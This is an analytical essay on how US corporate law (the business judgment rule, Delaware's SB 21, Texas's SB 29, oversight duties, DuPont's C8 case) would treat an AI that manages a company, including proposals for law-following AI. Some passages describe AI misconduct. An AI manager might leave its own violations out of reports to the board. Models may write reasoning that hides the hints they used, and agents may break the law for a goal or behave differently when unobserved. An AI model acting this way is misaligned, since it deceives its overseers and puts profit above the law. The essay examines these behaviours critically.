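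The Australian equivalent is stricter, because directors must also independently assess the advice. Bell doubts that they can do this when nobody knows what data the AI used or how it reached its conclusion.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Delaware and Texas strengthened managers' legal protection in 2025. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) rewrote § 144 of the Delaware Code, which covers deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Judges had generally examined such deals for entire fairness. Now a court cannot award damages or issue an order against a deal because of a director's conflict of interest if properly informed, disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, or if disinterested shareholders vote for it.

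Most deals with a controlling shareholder can also qualify through either kind of approval, although the directors must act through a committee with power to reject the deal. A deal that takes the company private needs both to qualify. A deal that has neither can still survive if it is fair. In a listed company, judges must also presume a director is disinterested if the board has found that director independent under stock exchange rules, unless the challenger has "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary.

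An investor in Clearway Energy argued that the law was unconstitutional, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (Klehr Harrison, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*, 2026). Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* reports that the court found the law neither removed the Court of Chancery's power to hear such claims nor unconstitutionally took away existing rights.

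The amended § 144 does not change the test for ordinary decisions, where nobody has a conflict. It would matter for an AI manager because a founder who writes the AI's instructions might own shares in a supplier, even though the AI owns none. Under the new definition, someone with a third of the votes can count as a controlling shareholder if they also have managerial authority and, in practice, as much power as a majority owner. Writing the instructions for an AI that runs the company looks like managerial authority, though courts have not yet considered this.

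Texas legislators went further and also covered ordinary decisions. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the official summary of the state's Senate Bill 29, describes a rule for listed companies and any others that opt in. Judges must presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and for the company's benefit, and that they obeyed the law and the company's governing documents. A shareholder who rebuts part of that presumption must still prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law.

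Trans Union's directors, who were only careless, would win under the Texas test even without a special clause in the charter. Texas law also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they sue on the company's behalf.

Except for acts beyond the company's powers, every breach on the Texas list depends on what someone knew or intended. If an AI made the decision and its human supervisors knew nothing about it, a challenger might find nobody who had the required knowledge or intent.

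### How wide the gap is

The best-known account of this pattern is Melvin Eisenberg's *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review in Corporate Law* (1993). In many areas of law, the standard for how people should act is also the test courts apply. For example, people should drive carefully, and they are liable if they don't. In corporate law, directors should make reasonable decisions, but judges ask only whether a decision was rational, which is a much easier test to pass.

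Eisenberg thought there were good reasons for the difference. A sensible risk can turn out badly, and a judge looking back may mistake it for a foolish one. A doctor can often defend a decision by pointing to accepted medical practice, but many business decisions are one of a kind. And if directors had to pay whenever a reasonable-looking risk turned out badly, they would stop taking risks that shareholders want them to take.

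Because of this gap, courts protect very different decisions. In the factory example, shareholders would gain $500,000 from a dirtier but lawful process. A board that refused to switch, saying that good local relations would be worth more in the long run, would be just as safe in court as a board that went ahead. The choice would determine whether the neighbours suffered $4.5 million of uncompensated losses, but no judge applying corporate law would ask which board was right. The court that protected Wrigley's daytime baseball would presumably also have protected an owner who installed lights over the residents' objections.

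### Would the reasons for deference apply to an AI?

Before applying the business judgment rule, a court would have to find that somebody had made a judgment. In *Aronson*, the Delaware Supreme Court said the rule does not apply where directors have abdicated their functions or, without a conscious decision, failed to act. Bell takes a similar view of Australia's statutory rule, which requires directors to believe rationally that the decision is in the company's best interests. Directors must do their own reasoning, though it need not be convincing. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use this defence.

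Directors themselves decide whether to hand a business over to an AI. If they compared several systems, tested the one they chose and limited its powers, a Delaware judge might well treat that choice much like the hiring of a chief executive. Shareholders could then challenge the AI's later decisions mainly by claiming that the directors had chosen badly, abdicated their role or ignored warnings. They could not sue the AI, which has no legal personality. A careless decision by an AI manager could therefore be harder to challenge than the same decision by a human officer, whom shareholders can at least name as a defendant.

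Courts might still have to review an AI's decisions directly if a statute let it serve as a director or officer, or if judges treated its decisions as the board's own. They would then need to decide whether the usual reasons for deference still applied.

Judges often say they defer to managers because they lack business skill. This has never fully explained their deference, since judges and juries decide, with the help of expert witnesses, whether surgeons and engineers were negligent, and the Delaware Court of Chancery regularly values whole companies. An AI manager could widen the gap in skill if it became much better at business than any judge. But a judge could get help from other AI systems. An expert could give twenty of these systems the same file the AI manager had, and if nineteen rejected the deal, the judge would have useful evidence.

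That evidence would not settle the case. Delaware law lets managers choose their own time horizon and decide how much risk to take, so the AI manager might have disagreed with the other nineteen only on those points. Systems trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes. The argument that judges lack the skill to review business decisions is weaker than it was, but they would still struggle to say which answer was correct.

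Hindsight is a harder problem. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A second group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had then happened, and most of them found the city negligent. A judge reviewing an AI's failed investment would also know how it turned out, and might be harsher if people expect machines to foresee more. It would help if the AI had recorded its estimate of the chance of failure, say 10%, and its reasons before investing.

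The fear of making managers too cautious depends on their having to pay for losses themselves. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware explained why in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996). Directors usually own little of the company, so they would receive only a small part of the gain from a risky project but could owe the entire loss.

If a company can choose between a certain $50 million and an even chance of $110 million or nothing, the gamble is worth $5 million more on average. A director who owns 0.1% of the shares would receive $5,000 of that. But if the director also faced a one-in-fifty chance of having to repay the lost $50 million when the gamble failed, the director's expected cost would be $500,000. The director would refuse the gamble, even if every shareholder wanted it.

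An AI has no savings to lose, but if directors or the AI's supplier had to pay when its gambles failed, they would instruct or train it to avoid risk, and shareholders would still miss out on risks worth taking. This is a good reason to protect people from ruinous damages, but not to keep an AI's decisions away from judges altogether. A court could review a decision and order the company to change it without making anyone pay for the loss.

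### What if a court can rerun the decision?

The federal appeals court in *Joy v. North*, the 1982 case about risk and diversified shareholders, gave another reason for deference, which is that judges cannot easily reconstruct, years later, a decision that directors made quickly and with imperfect information. Directors forget their reasoning, and minutes are usually brief.

An AI manager could keep a record of every document it opened, every instruction it received and the reasoning it wrote out before it acted. If the developer had kept the version of the model that made a decision, an expert could rerun that decision hundreds of times with the same inputs, and could change one fact to see what difference it made.

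An expert could rerun an AI manager's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human board. This would make some parts of the business judgment presumption easier to test. Suppose that an AI manager awarded a contract to a firm that belonged to the company's founder. An expert could rerun the choice 200 times with the founder's name on the bid and 200 times with a stranger's. If the bid won 180 times with the founder's name and 60 times with the stranger's, shareholders would have strong evidence of favouritism.

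The written reasoning would be less reliable evidence than the experiment. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a test question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often, but a court would need evidence of that before taking an AI's explanation at face value. Reruns can also go wrong if the original records are incomplete, or if the websites and market prices the AI relied on have since changed. Even a perfect rerun would show only how the AI decides, not whether it decided well.

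Shareholders would also have to obtain the logs. SB 21 narrowed what shareholders in Delaware can inspect before they sue, so they can now usually see mostly formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. An AI's working logs would not normally be included, though a judge can sometimes order a company to produce more. The Texas law of 2025 excludes emails and similar electronic communications from inspection unless they affect something the company does. An AI manager's logs might well fall within that exception.

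Once a lawsuit begins, the other side can usually demand far more records. Bell expects directors' use of AI to produce "a new avalanche" of them. Companies may prefer to destroy these records before anyone sues, and Bell notes that one AI tool for boards already advertises that it can delete meeting transcripts after use. Reruns would be of little use to shareholders unless the law also required companies to keep the records.

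However, complete records would expose generosity as well as wrongdoing, which could be unwelcome. Wrigley won because judges could imagine a business reason for his policy, while Craigslist's owners lost after openly defending a purpose that did not include profit for eBay. Human directors who want to spare their workers can say, and half believe, that treating people well increases profit in the long run.

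An AI manager might instead record that keeping a factory open would cost shareholders $8 million and bring them no benefit. If it kept the factory open anyway, a shareholder could use the record to argue that the company had deliberately pursued some other purpose, which is a form of bad faith under *Disney*. Better evidence would make shareholder value easier to enforce, so workers and neighbours could lose some of the protection that vagueness now gives them.

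### Proposals to change the rule

Most proposals so far concern human directors who use AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that directors' existing duty to be informed will increasingly require them to use it. They call this expected duty the "AI judgment rule". Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they decide without reasonable information, and as AI analysis becomes cheaper, more accurate and more common, they will find it harder to justify deciding without it. Helleringer and Möslein suggest that courts may also come to expect directors to use AI to correct their own biases, such as favouring evidence for what they already believe.

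The duty would have limits. Helleringer and Möslein quote a Delaware decision, *RJR Nabisco* (1989), in which the judge said that how much information to gather is itself a business judgment. A board can weigh the cost of more information, though courts still insist on a minimum. AI forecasts are also much less useful where there is little relevant past data, as in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis. Even for hiring executives, Helleringer and Möslein cite research that left 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. Bell accepts that consulting an AI may sometimes help directors defend a decision, but thinks requiring boards to search the whole "universe" of digital information would be too prescriptive.

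A stronger duty to be informed would have made Trans Union's directors do more work. It would hardly constrain an AI manager, which could read every contract and prepare a dozen valuations in the time the Trans Union board spent deliberating. Delaware judges examine the process to avoid judging the result, and an AI could produce an impressive process for almost any result, such as an equally thorough file for closing a factory or keeping it open.

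In *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, Siebecker (2026) proposes replacing the gross negligence standard with one that requires directors to show reasonable diligence with the technology available to them. A large company could not ignore standard analytic tools and then plead ignorance. Directors who made good-faith efforts to understand the tools, sought expert help and recorded their discussions would receive substantial protection from liability.

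Siebecker also hopes that better analysis would benefit stakeholders, since harm to workers or communities is often an early warning of trouble for the company. Managers would have a better estimate of the formula's *r*, the share of the harm that returns to the company. That would help the factory's neighbours if managers had been underestimating *r*, but if *r* is in fact small, the analysis would confirm that the harm is profitable.

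Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that judges defer to directors on the assumption that directors make their own decisions, which is doubtful when directors act on the output of systems they can neither understand nor question. The EU's AI Act does not regulate boards directly, but it requires human oversight, risk assessment and documentation for some important uses of AI, such as employment and credit. Montagnani and Passador expect these requirements to influence what courts regard as proper care, perhaps outside the EU too.

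Montagnani and Passador imagine a company whose AI, trained on past performance, gradually moves staff away from rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased. Months later a parliamentary inquiry uncovers a pattern of exclusion, and the directors cannot explain how the system's settings were chosen or why nobody checked its effects. Montagnani and Passador warn that boards can produce all the required paperwork without exercising real judgment, so full documentation might not have prevented this.

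Montagnani and Passador also think an AI system can create a conflict of interest. A supplier might design it to favour the supplier's own products, or a director might adjust it to favour firms the director owns shares in. In *Del Monte* (2011), the Delaware Court of Chancery faulted directors for failing to question financial advisers who had conflicts of interest. Montagnani and Passador think courts may come to expect directors to scrutinise AI systems and the companies that sell them in the same way.

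Their paper favors keeping the business judgment rule, but defends deference only where AI informs human judgment without replacing it. *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, a bolder article by Passador and Montagnani, proposes a "BJR 2.0" that would protect directors only if they can show that they questioned the AI and recorded why they relied on it.

On either version, a court would have little reason to defer to a company whose AI made the executive decisions alone, so it would need another test. It could not realistically review every price and staffing decision for entire fairness. If it asked whether each decision was reasonable, it would have to measure reasonableness against some goal, and in Delaware that goal is shareholder value.

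### The case for leaving the rule alone

Judges can already deal with the clearest abuses by treating blind reliance on an AI as abdication or as gross negligence in gathering information, and a deliberately biased system as evidence of disloyalty. A special rule for AI-made decisions would have to define which decisions count as AI-made. Many directors already use AI to prepare for meetings, so shareholders and boards would spend a good deal of money arguing about whether a human had really made the decision.

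A state that reviewed AI-run companies more strictly might lose them, because their founders could incorporate wherever courts were most lenient. The sponsor of the Texas bill presented it as a way to make Texas "the corporate law capital of America" and attract companies that would otherwise choose Delaware or Nevada.

Stricter review could also hurt the people reformers most want to protect. The present rule protects both the board that kept the cleaner factory and the board that chose the dirtier process. A court that compared an AI's decisions closely with the standard of conduct would be checking whether they maximised shareholder value. The first board would then have to justify the $500,000 it gave up, while the second could easily defend its choice.

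These are good reasons to keep judges away from the merits, but not to leave the rest of the law as it is. A narrow reform could require companies to keep an AI manager's logs and preserve access to the version of the model that made each important decision, and let shareholders use reruns of those decisions to look for conflicts of interest. Judges would learn more about whether a decision was honest without having to rule on whether it was wise. But the same logs could be used against an AI that had been generous to outsiders, unless the company's charter or a new statute allowed such generosity.

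Deference might also do more harm if many companies used the same AI. The point in *Joy v. North* about diversified shareholders assumes that one company's failed gamble has little to do with another's. If a single model ran several hundred companies, one flaw in its judgment could damage them all at once, and diversification would protect shareholders much less. Each board might have been justified in using the model, and a judge who looked at one company at a time could miss the danger.

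## May a manager break the law when it pays?

Under the Delaware goal, the law is a limit on managers' choices. A different rule would have managers count the expected fine as one more cost and break the law whenever the expected profit was larger.

Suppose a manufacturer could save $10 million by dumping waste illegally. The authorities catch one dumper in ten and fine the company $60 million, so the fine costs $6 million on average. A manager who treats the law as a cost would dump the waste because the company gains $4 million on average, but one who treats the law as a limit would rule out dumping without doing this calculation.

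### Loyalty forbids profitable crime

The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," in a case about the coal company Massey Energy. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had issued 10,653 safety citations and orders against the company in the previous year, and Massey had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over mine safety. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive, Don Blankenship, had knowingly put miners at risk to raise profits, and that the directors had made only a token effort to stop him.

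The court said that a manager who knowingly causes a Delaware company to seek profit through illegal acts is not being loyal to it. It based this on the corporate statute, which lets people form companies only for lawful business and lawful acts. In an earlier bribery case, it had said that the rule holds even if the manager believes the crime will be profitable. Managers can lobby to change a law they dislike, but until it changes they must try in good faith to obey it.

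The rule covers knowing violations of law, but not every legal obligation. Directors may usually break a contract and pay damages if that is better for the company. Delaware law therefore treats contract damages, unlike fines for illegal acts, roughly as a price.

The court thought the shareholders' claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but it refused to stop Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. After the sale, the court dismissed the claims because shareholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017). No court ever decided whether Massey's directors had been disloyal. Blankenship went to prison for a year, but for the crime of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

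Corporate law is a weak way to punish profitable crime because it relies on shareholders to sue and on the company having lost money. If a company profits from breaking the law and is never caught, there is no loss to recover. Even in *Massey*, where the losses were enormous, the judge observed that proving deliberate law-breaking might hurt the shareholders by exposing the company to larger fines and punitive damages.

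### The duty to watch for law-breaking

Directors can also be liable for failing to notice other people's crimes. This duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Chancellor Allen said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

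The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after a bank paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system or consciously ignore the one they have. Either way, a shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treated such a failure as bad faith and therefore disloyalty, so a charter cannot excuse it. The bank's directors won because they had a reasonable system, even though it failed.

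Shareholders have had more success since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell's managers did run safety programmes, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety, the most important legal risk for a company that sold only ice cream.

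In *McDonald's* (2023), Laster held that officers owe the duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. An officer must usually oversee only their own area and report serious warning signs upwards, but a chief executive must oversee the whole company. A human chief executive who left everything to an AI would still have that duty.

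No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) warns that companies have adopted AI so fast that even well-governed ones may lack the minimum reporting system. The law firm adds that checks by individual departments would not be enough, because the board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company. Directors also have no settled regulatory standard they could cite to prove they had done enough.

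The existing tests would fit some cases easily. Directors who put an AI in charge of a food company and arranged no way of learning about contamination would be much like Blue Bell's board. If they learned from the AI's reports that it was falsifying safety records, and did nothing, they would be consciously ignoring a warning. The case is more difficult if the AI leaves its violations out of the monthly summaries it sends the board. The directors would then have a reporting system and no warning signs, so a shareholder would struggle to prove bad faith.

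*Short-Changing Compliance* (2018) argues that this standard is too lax even for human managers, because courts developed it before companies routinely paid executives in stock. Executives who own stock benefit when saving money on compliance raises the share price. An AI owns no stock, but an instruction to raise the share price would give it much the same reason to spend less on compliance.

Stricter liability for oversight would still not cover lawful harm. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. Directors' duty to watch for law-breaking does not extend to damage the company can legally do.

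### Are some fines just prices?

The best-known defence of profitable law-breaking comes from Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*. They argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations merely because they exist. In their view, the penalty shows how much lawmakers want companies to sacrifice to comply, so managers not only may but should break a rule when doing so is worth more than the penalty. Their argument excludes violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

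Mokhiber's *Rotten to the Core*, which is hostile to Easterbrook and Fischel's view that managers may break the law when it pays, illustrates the view with a delivery truck that double-parks. The example supports their view. Suppose a double-parked truck costs other drivers $50 in delays, and the police ticket one truck in four. A $200 fine would then cost the delivery company $50 on average, the same as the harm. The company would double-park only for deliveries worth more than $50 to it, and the city would be better off than if every truck circled the block. Few people would call the company's managers disloyal for paying the tickets.

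For fines to make companies pay, on average, for the harm they cause, each fine must equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the authorities catch only one polluter in ten, pollution that does $5 million of damage needs a fine of $50 million. A $5 million fine would cost the polluter only $500,000 on average. Lawmakers would have to know the harm and the chance of detection, and revise the fine whenever either changed.

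A fine also differs from an ordinary price because a company can reduce the amount it expects to pay by destroying evidence. Braithwaite, in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct*, argues that treating penalties as prices makes violations harder to detect and deter, makes the authorities wait until harm has happened, and weakens the law's moral force. Easterbrook and Fischel's wider theory leaves the protection of workers and the public to other institutions. Kovvali and Strine (2023), in *The Win-Win That Wasn't*, object that investors can profit by shifting costs to other people and political power to themselves. A company with enough influence could help set the fine that it later treats as society's estimate of the harm.

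Governments may enforce a law weakly because they lack inspectors or because proper enforcement would invade people's privacy, as a speaker for Knowledge at Wharton points out. A low chance of detection may therefore not mean that lawmakers care little about the offence. Tax evasion is still unacceptable even though the tax office cannot search every home. A manager who multiplies the fine by the chance of detection is treating limits on enforcement as permission to break the law.

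It is harder to demand that a company obey the law when its competitors don't. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* considers businesses whose rivals break the law freely or accept light penalties as a cost of doing business. An honest company may lose customers to these rivals, which is arguably unfair. Delaware law makes no exception for this situation, and a general exception would be dangerous because each company could use the others' violations as an excuse. Enforcing the law better against all companies would do more to solve the problem than appealing to the honest company's duty.

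Easterbrook and Fischel were describing what the law ought to expect of managers. Delaware law does not follow their view, as *Massey* makes plain. Their view is a better guide to the effective objective, in which a ban counts only to the extent that someone is likely to enforce it. Every ban then matters only as an expected penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it, including the bans on violence that Easterbrook and Fischel excluded from their argument.

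### The calculation, with and without a human

A manager with only that objective would follow a version of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime:

**Break the rule if *B* > *p* × (*F* + *M*).**

*B* is what the company gains by breaking the law, and *p* is the chance of getting caught. *F* is what the company would then lose, including fines, damages and lost business. *M* is the manager's personal loss, such as a prison sentence or a ruined career, measured by how much company profit the manager would give up to avoid it.

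In the dumping example, *B* is $10 million, *p* is 10% and *F* is $60 million. Suppose the chief executive would give up $50 million of the company's money to avoid prison, so *M* is $50 million. The expected cost of dumping is then 10% of $110 million, or $11 million, which is more than *B*, so the chief executive obeys the law. If *M* is zero and everything else stays the same, the expected cost falls to $6 million and the manager dumps the waste.

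To stop a manager whose *M* is zero, the government would have to raise the fine above $100 million or catch more than one dumper in six. A larger fine works only if the company can pay it. If the company has just $80 million, its expected loss is at most $8 million, so dumping still pays no matter how large the fine is.

An AI manager has no savings, and no court can imprison it or ban it from office. Its training might have made it strongly averse to crime, but that aversion would not come from fear of punishment. The people around it can still be punished, and an owner who orders an AI to dump waste can go to prison. The risk of lawbreaking is greater when the owner sets only a profit target and never asks how the AI meets it, because many serious penalties depend on proof of what a person knew or intended.

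The formula probably exaggerates how closely people respond to penalties. Asked whether expensive compliance programmes work, William Laufer cites a review by Sally Simpson and colleagues and says there is not much evidence that companies are deterred at all (*William Laufer on the Corporate Compliance Game*, Corporate Crime Reporter). A human manager may obey or break the law without doing the calculation, but an AI manager could do it every day for every rule the company faces.

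### DuPont and C8

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines a real case using thousands of internal documents from the chemical company DuPont. From 1951, DuPont used C8, also called PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s, its staff knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. DuPont had also monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers exposed to C8, and two had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. It moved female workers out of the unit but did not tell the public.

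In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected local tap water and found C8 in it. Senior executives met that May to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it and install equipment to reduce the pollution, or keep using it without the equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but DuPont continued without the equipment and more than doubled its production.

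According to a memo from the meeting, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to a total of $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate the cost of the pollution to people's health at $369 million or more. That figure counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, and leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived. Continuing to make Teflon with an incinerator was clearly the best option for society, since it would have kept DuPont's profits and prevented much of the harm.

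It was probably not the best option for shareholders. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion, including about $457 million in a 2005 settlement and $670 million in 2017, but money due decades later is worth little today. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, and get a total of about $100 million. At that rate, the $670 million paid in 2017 was worth about $31 million when the executives met.

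A manager who cared only about shareholders would compare the $18.8 million cost of the equipment with the $100 million cost of getting caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Polluting was better for shareholders if that chance seemed lower than about 19%. This leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, which Shapira and Zingales expect was small.

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont paid so much only after four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health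 study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to the six diseases. If each event had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%.

That last step is weaker than the rest of the analysis. Some of the four events mainly made the payments larger, and another lawyer or another study might have led to a similar result. There is better evidence that detection was generally rare. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had not disclosed. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

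The executives had little to fear personally. By 2003, when the press began to cover the matter seriously, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the news coverage and found no mention of the executives who had made the decision. Human managers can evidently have an *M* close to zero too, if the harm takes long enough to appear.

The documents show DuPont executives who were unsure how bad the harm was and preferred not to find out, though they do not clearly show that anyone deliberately chose to hurt people. In 1991, when company scientists asked for money to study C8 further, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales want courts to strengthen the oversight duty so that bad news from the bottom of a company reaches the top. An AI manager with access to every file would have less excuse for ignorance. But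 a manager who knew all the DuPont figures and cared only about shareholders would still have had reason to pollute, which suggests that better information would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

### An AI that refuses

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, even for the people they work for. An agent would be loyal to its owner only within the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that an agent should obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

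O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that treat the law as a reason to act in itself, unlike the "bad man" described by the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a prediction of what courts will do to him. An AI manager built this way would obey the law even if it had no personal loss to fear. It would rule out illegal dumping whatever the fine and the chance of detection, as Delaware law already requires in theory.

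O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about government. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, but a government staffed by what they call "AI henchmen" would carry them out, and legal immunities often protect the state from lawsuits afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a company whenever penalties are too weak or come too late. They present their proposal as an addition to making developers and users liable, which has its own difficulties.

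Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, look up changes and reason about how they apply. A future agent could also consult a lawyer in hard cases. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, though they did not try to reach a consensus.

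Giving duties to something that is not a legal person may sound odd. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for legal analogues, including one in Spanish law, and questions whether developers can make the idea work technically. The technical doubt is more serious, because an agent that knows the law may still break it to reach a goal, as agents have done in business experiments, and an agent that behaves well in tests may behave differently when nobody is checking.

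### Unclear law, conflicting laws and lawful harm

Even an AI that tried to obey the law would often be unsure what the law required. The US law on toxic chemicals required DuPont to report evidence of a "substantial risk". Shapira and Zingales note that a company could tell regulators and itself that it had evidence of only some risk. An AI manager might estimate a 30% chance that a court would require a report, and would then need a rule for deciding whether to file one.

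An AI that refused every action with any chance of being illegal could hardly run a business, but one that went ahead whenever an action was more likely legal than not would break the law fairly often. A company that made 200 decisions a year, each with a 5% chance of being illegal, would break the law about ten times a year on average. Under a sensible design, the AI would need more certainty when the possible harm was severe or permanent, and would ask a human or a regulator when it was unclear whether an action was legal. Somebody would have to decide how much certainty to require, and an owner who wanted higher profits would want to require less.

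O'Keefe and colleagues ask agents to obey a broad set of laws, such as the core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but not to obey every rule equally strictly. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early informal version of the idea, likewise refers to a defined set of rules and calls obedience to all laws hard and unnecessary. This would let an AI manager double-park in an emergency, but it would also make the choice of laws important. The set would surely include laws against fraud, but it might not include a duty to report chemical risks, which was the duty most relevant to C8.

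Laws can also contradict each other. The United States forbids foreign companies under American ownership to trade with Cuba, while an EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with parts of that embargo, so a European subsidiary of an American company may be unable to obey both. An AI built never to break the law would then have no permitted option, unless the company could get an exemption or leave the business. If the AI chose by comparing the penalties, it would be treating fines as prices again. Its designers could tell it to put local law first, but that would be a poor rule in a country whose government demanded the names of dissidents. Human owners or directors would be better placed to make such choices and to be held accountable for them.

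The proposal is weakest against legal harm. The factory in the earlier example could switch to its dirtier process without breaking any law, so a law-following AI would have no reason to refuse. C8 is a mixed case. The 1976 statute left chemicals already in use largely unregulated, so DuPont could emit C8 for years without breaking a specific federal limit, but in 2005 it paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had failed to disclose information.

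A law-following AI running DuPont in 1984 might have reported what it knew to the EPA, which could have saved many people from illness if the agency had acted. Or it might have concluded that the evidence fell short of a substantial risk, carried on without the incinerator and lobbied for weak regulation, all within the law. DuPont had helped to shape the 1976 statute.

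## Where does the law rely on managers' conscience and reputation?

Much of the harm that companies can do is lawful, and courts seldom look into the decisions behind it. Companies still avoid harm more often than the law requires. Several scholars think this is because the people who run them feel guilt, dislike bad publicity and care what their neighbours think. An AI manager may lack all of these restraints, so it matters how much harm they prevent today.

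### The case for leaving managers some room

Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, gives the fullest argument that corporate law depends on managers' consciences, and that it should. Suppose a timber company could legally clear-cut its forest, but its managers refuse because most people would think it irresponsible. They admit that refusing will cost the shareholders money even in the long run. Elhauge thinks that the law usually lets them refuse, and that society is better off as a result.

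The argument starts from the premise that even the best laws leave some harmful conduct legal. A rule broad enough to ban every harmful act would also ban many useful ones, and lawmakers often learn of a new harm years after it has begun. Customers could punish such conduct but have little reason to. Elhauge imagines furniture that costs $1 less because the company clear-cuts forests, which does harm that buyers themselves value at $10. Each buyer still gains by taking the discount, because one purchase will not change the company's policy.

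Social pressure and guilt prevent some of the harm that the law doesn't. The owner of a small sawmill who strips a hillside of trees has to live with angry neighbours, an embarrassed family and a bad conscience. Shareholders in a large timber company feel almost none of this because they are anonymous, most of them don't know what the company is doing, and each has too few votes to make it worth finding out. A shareholder who sells in protest gives up the profits without saving any trees.

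Managers face more social and moral pressure than shareholders do. Protesters gather outside their offices, letters arrive, and they can see the stumps. Shareholders escape this pressure, so a manager who did exactly what they wanted would tend to behave worse than the sawmill's owner. Courts defer to business decisions, which gives managers room to respond to the pressure. They would lose that room if courts actually enforced a duty to maximise profit. Any single shareholder could sue, so the one who cared least about the forest would in effect set the company's policy.

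The earlier formula for shareholder value can show what conscience adds. In that formula, harm to outsiders, *X(a)*, counts only for the fraction *r* that comes back to the company. A manager with a conscience chooses as if maximising:

***G(a)* − (*r* + *c*) × *X(a)***

Here *c* is how much of the company's money the manager would give up to prevent a dollar of harm. In the factory example, the dirtier process saves $1 million, does $5 million of damage, and has an *r* of one tenth. A manager whose *c* is more than 10 cents keeps the cleaner process. Courts would protect that choice and would equally protect a manager whose *c* is zero.

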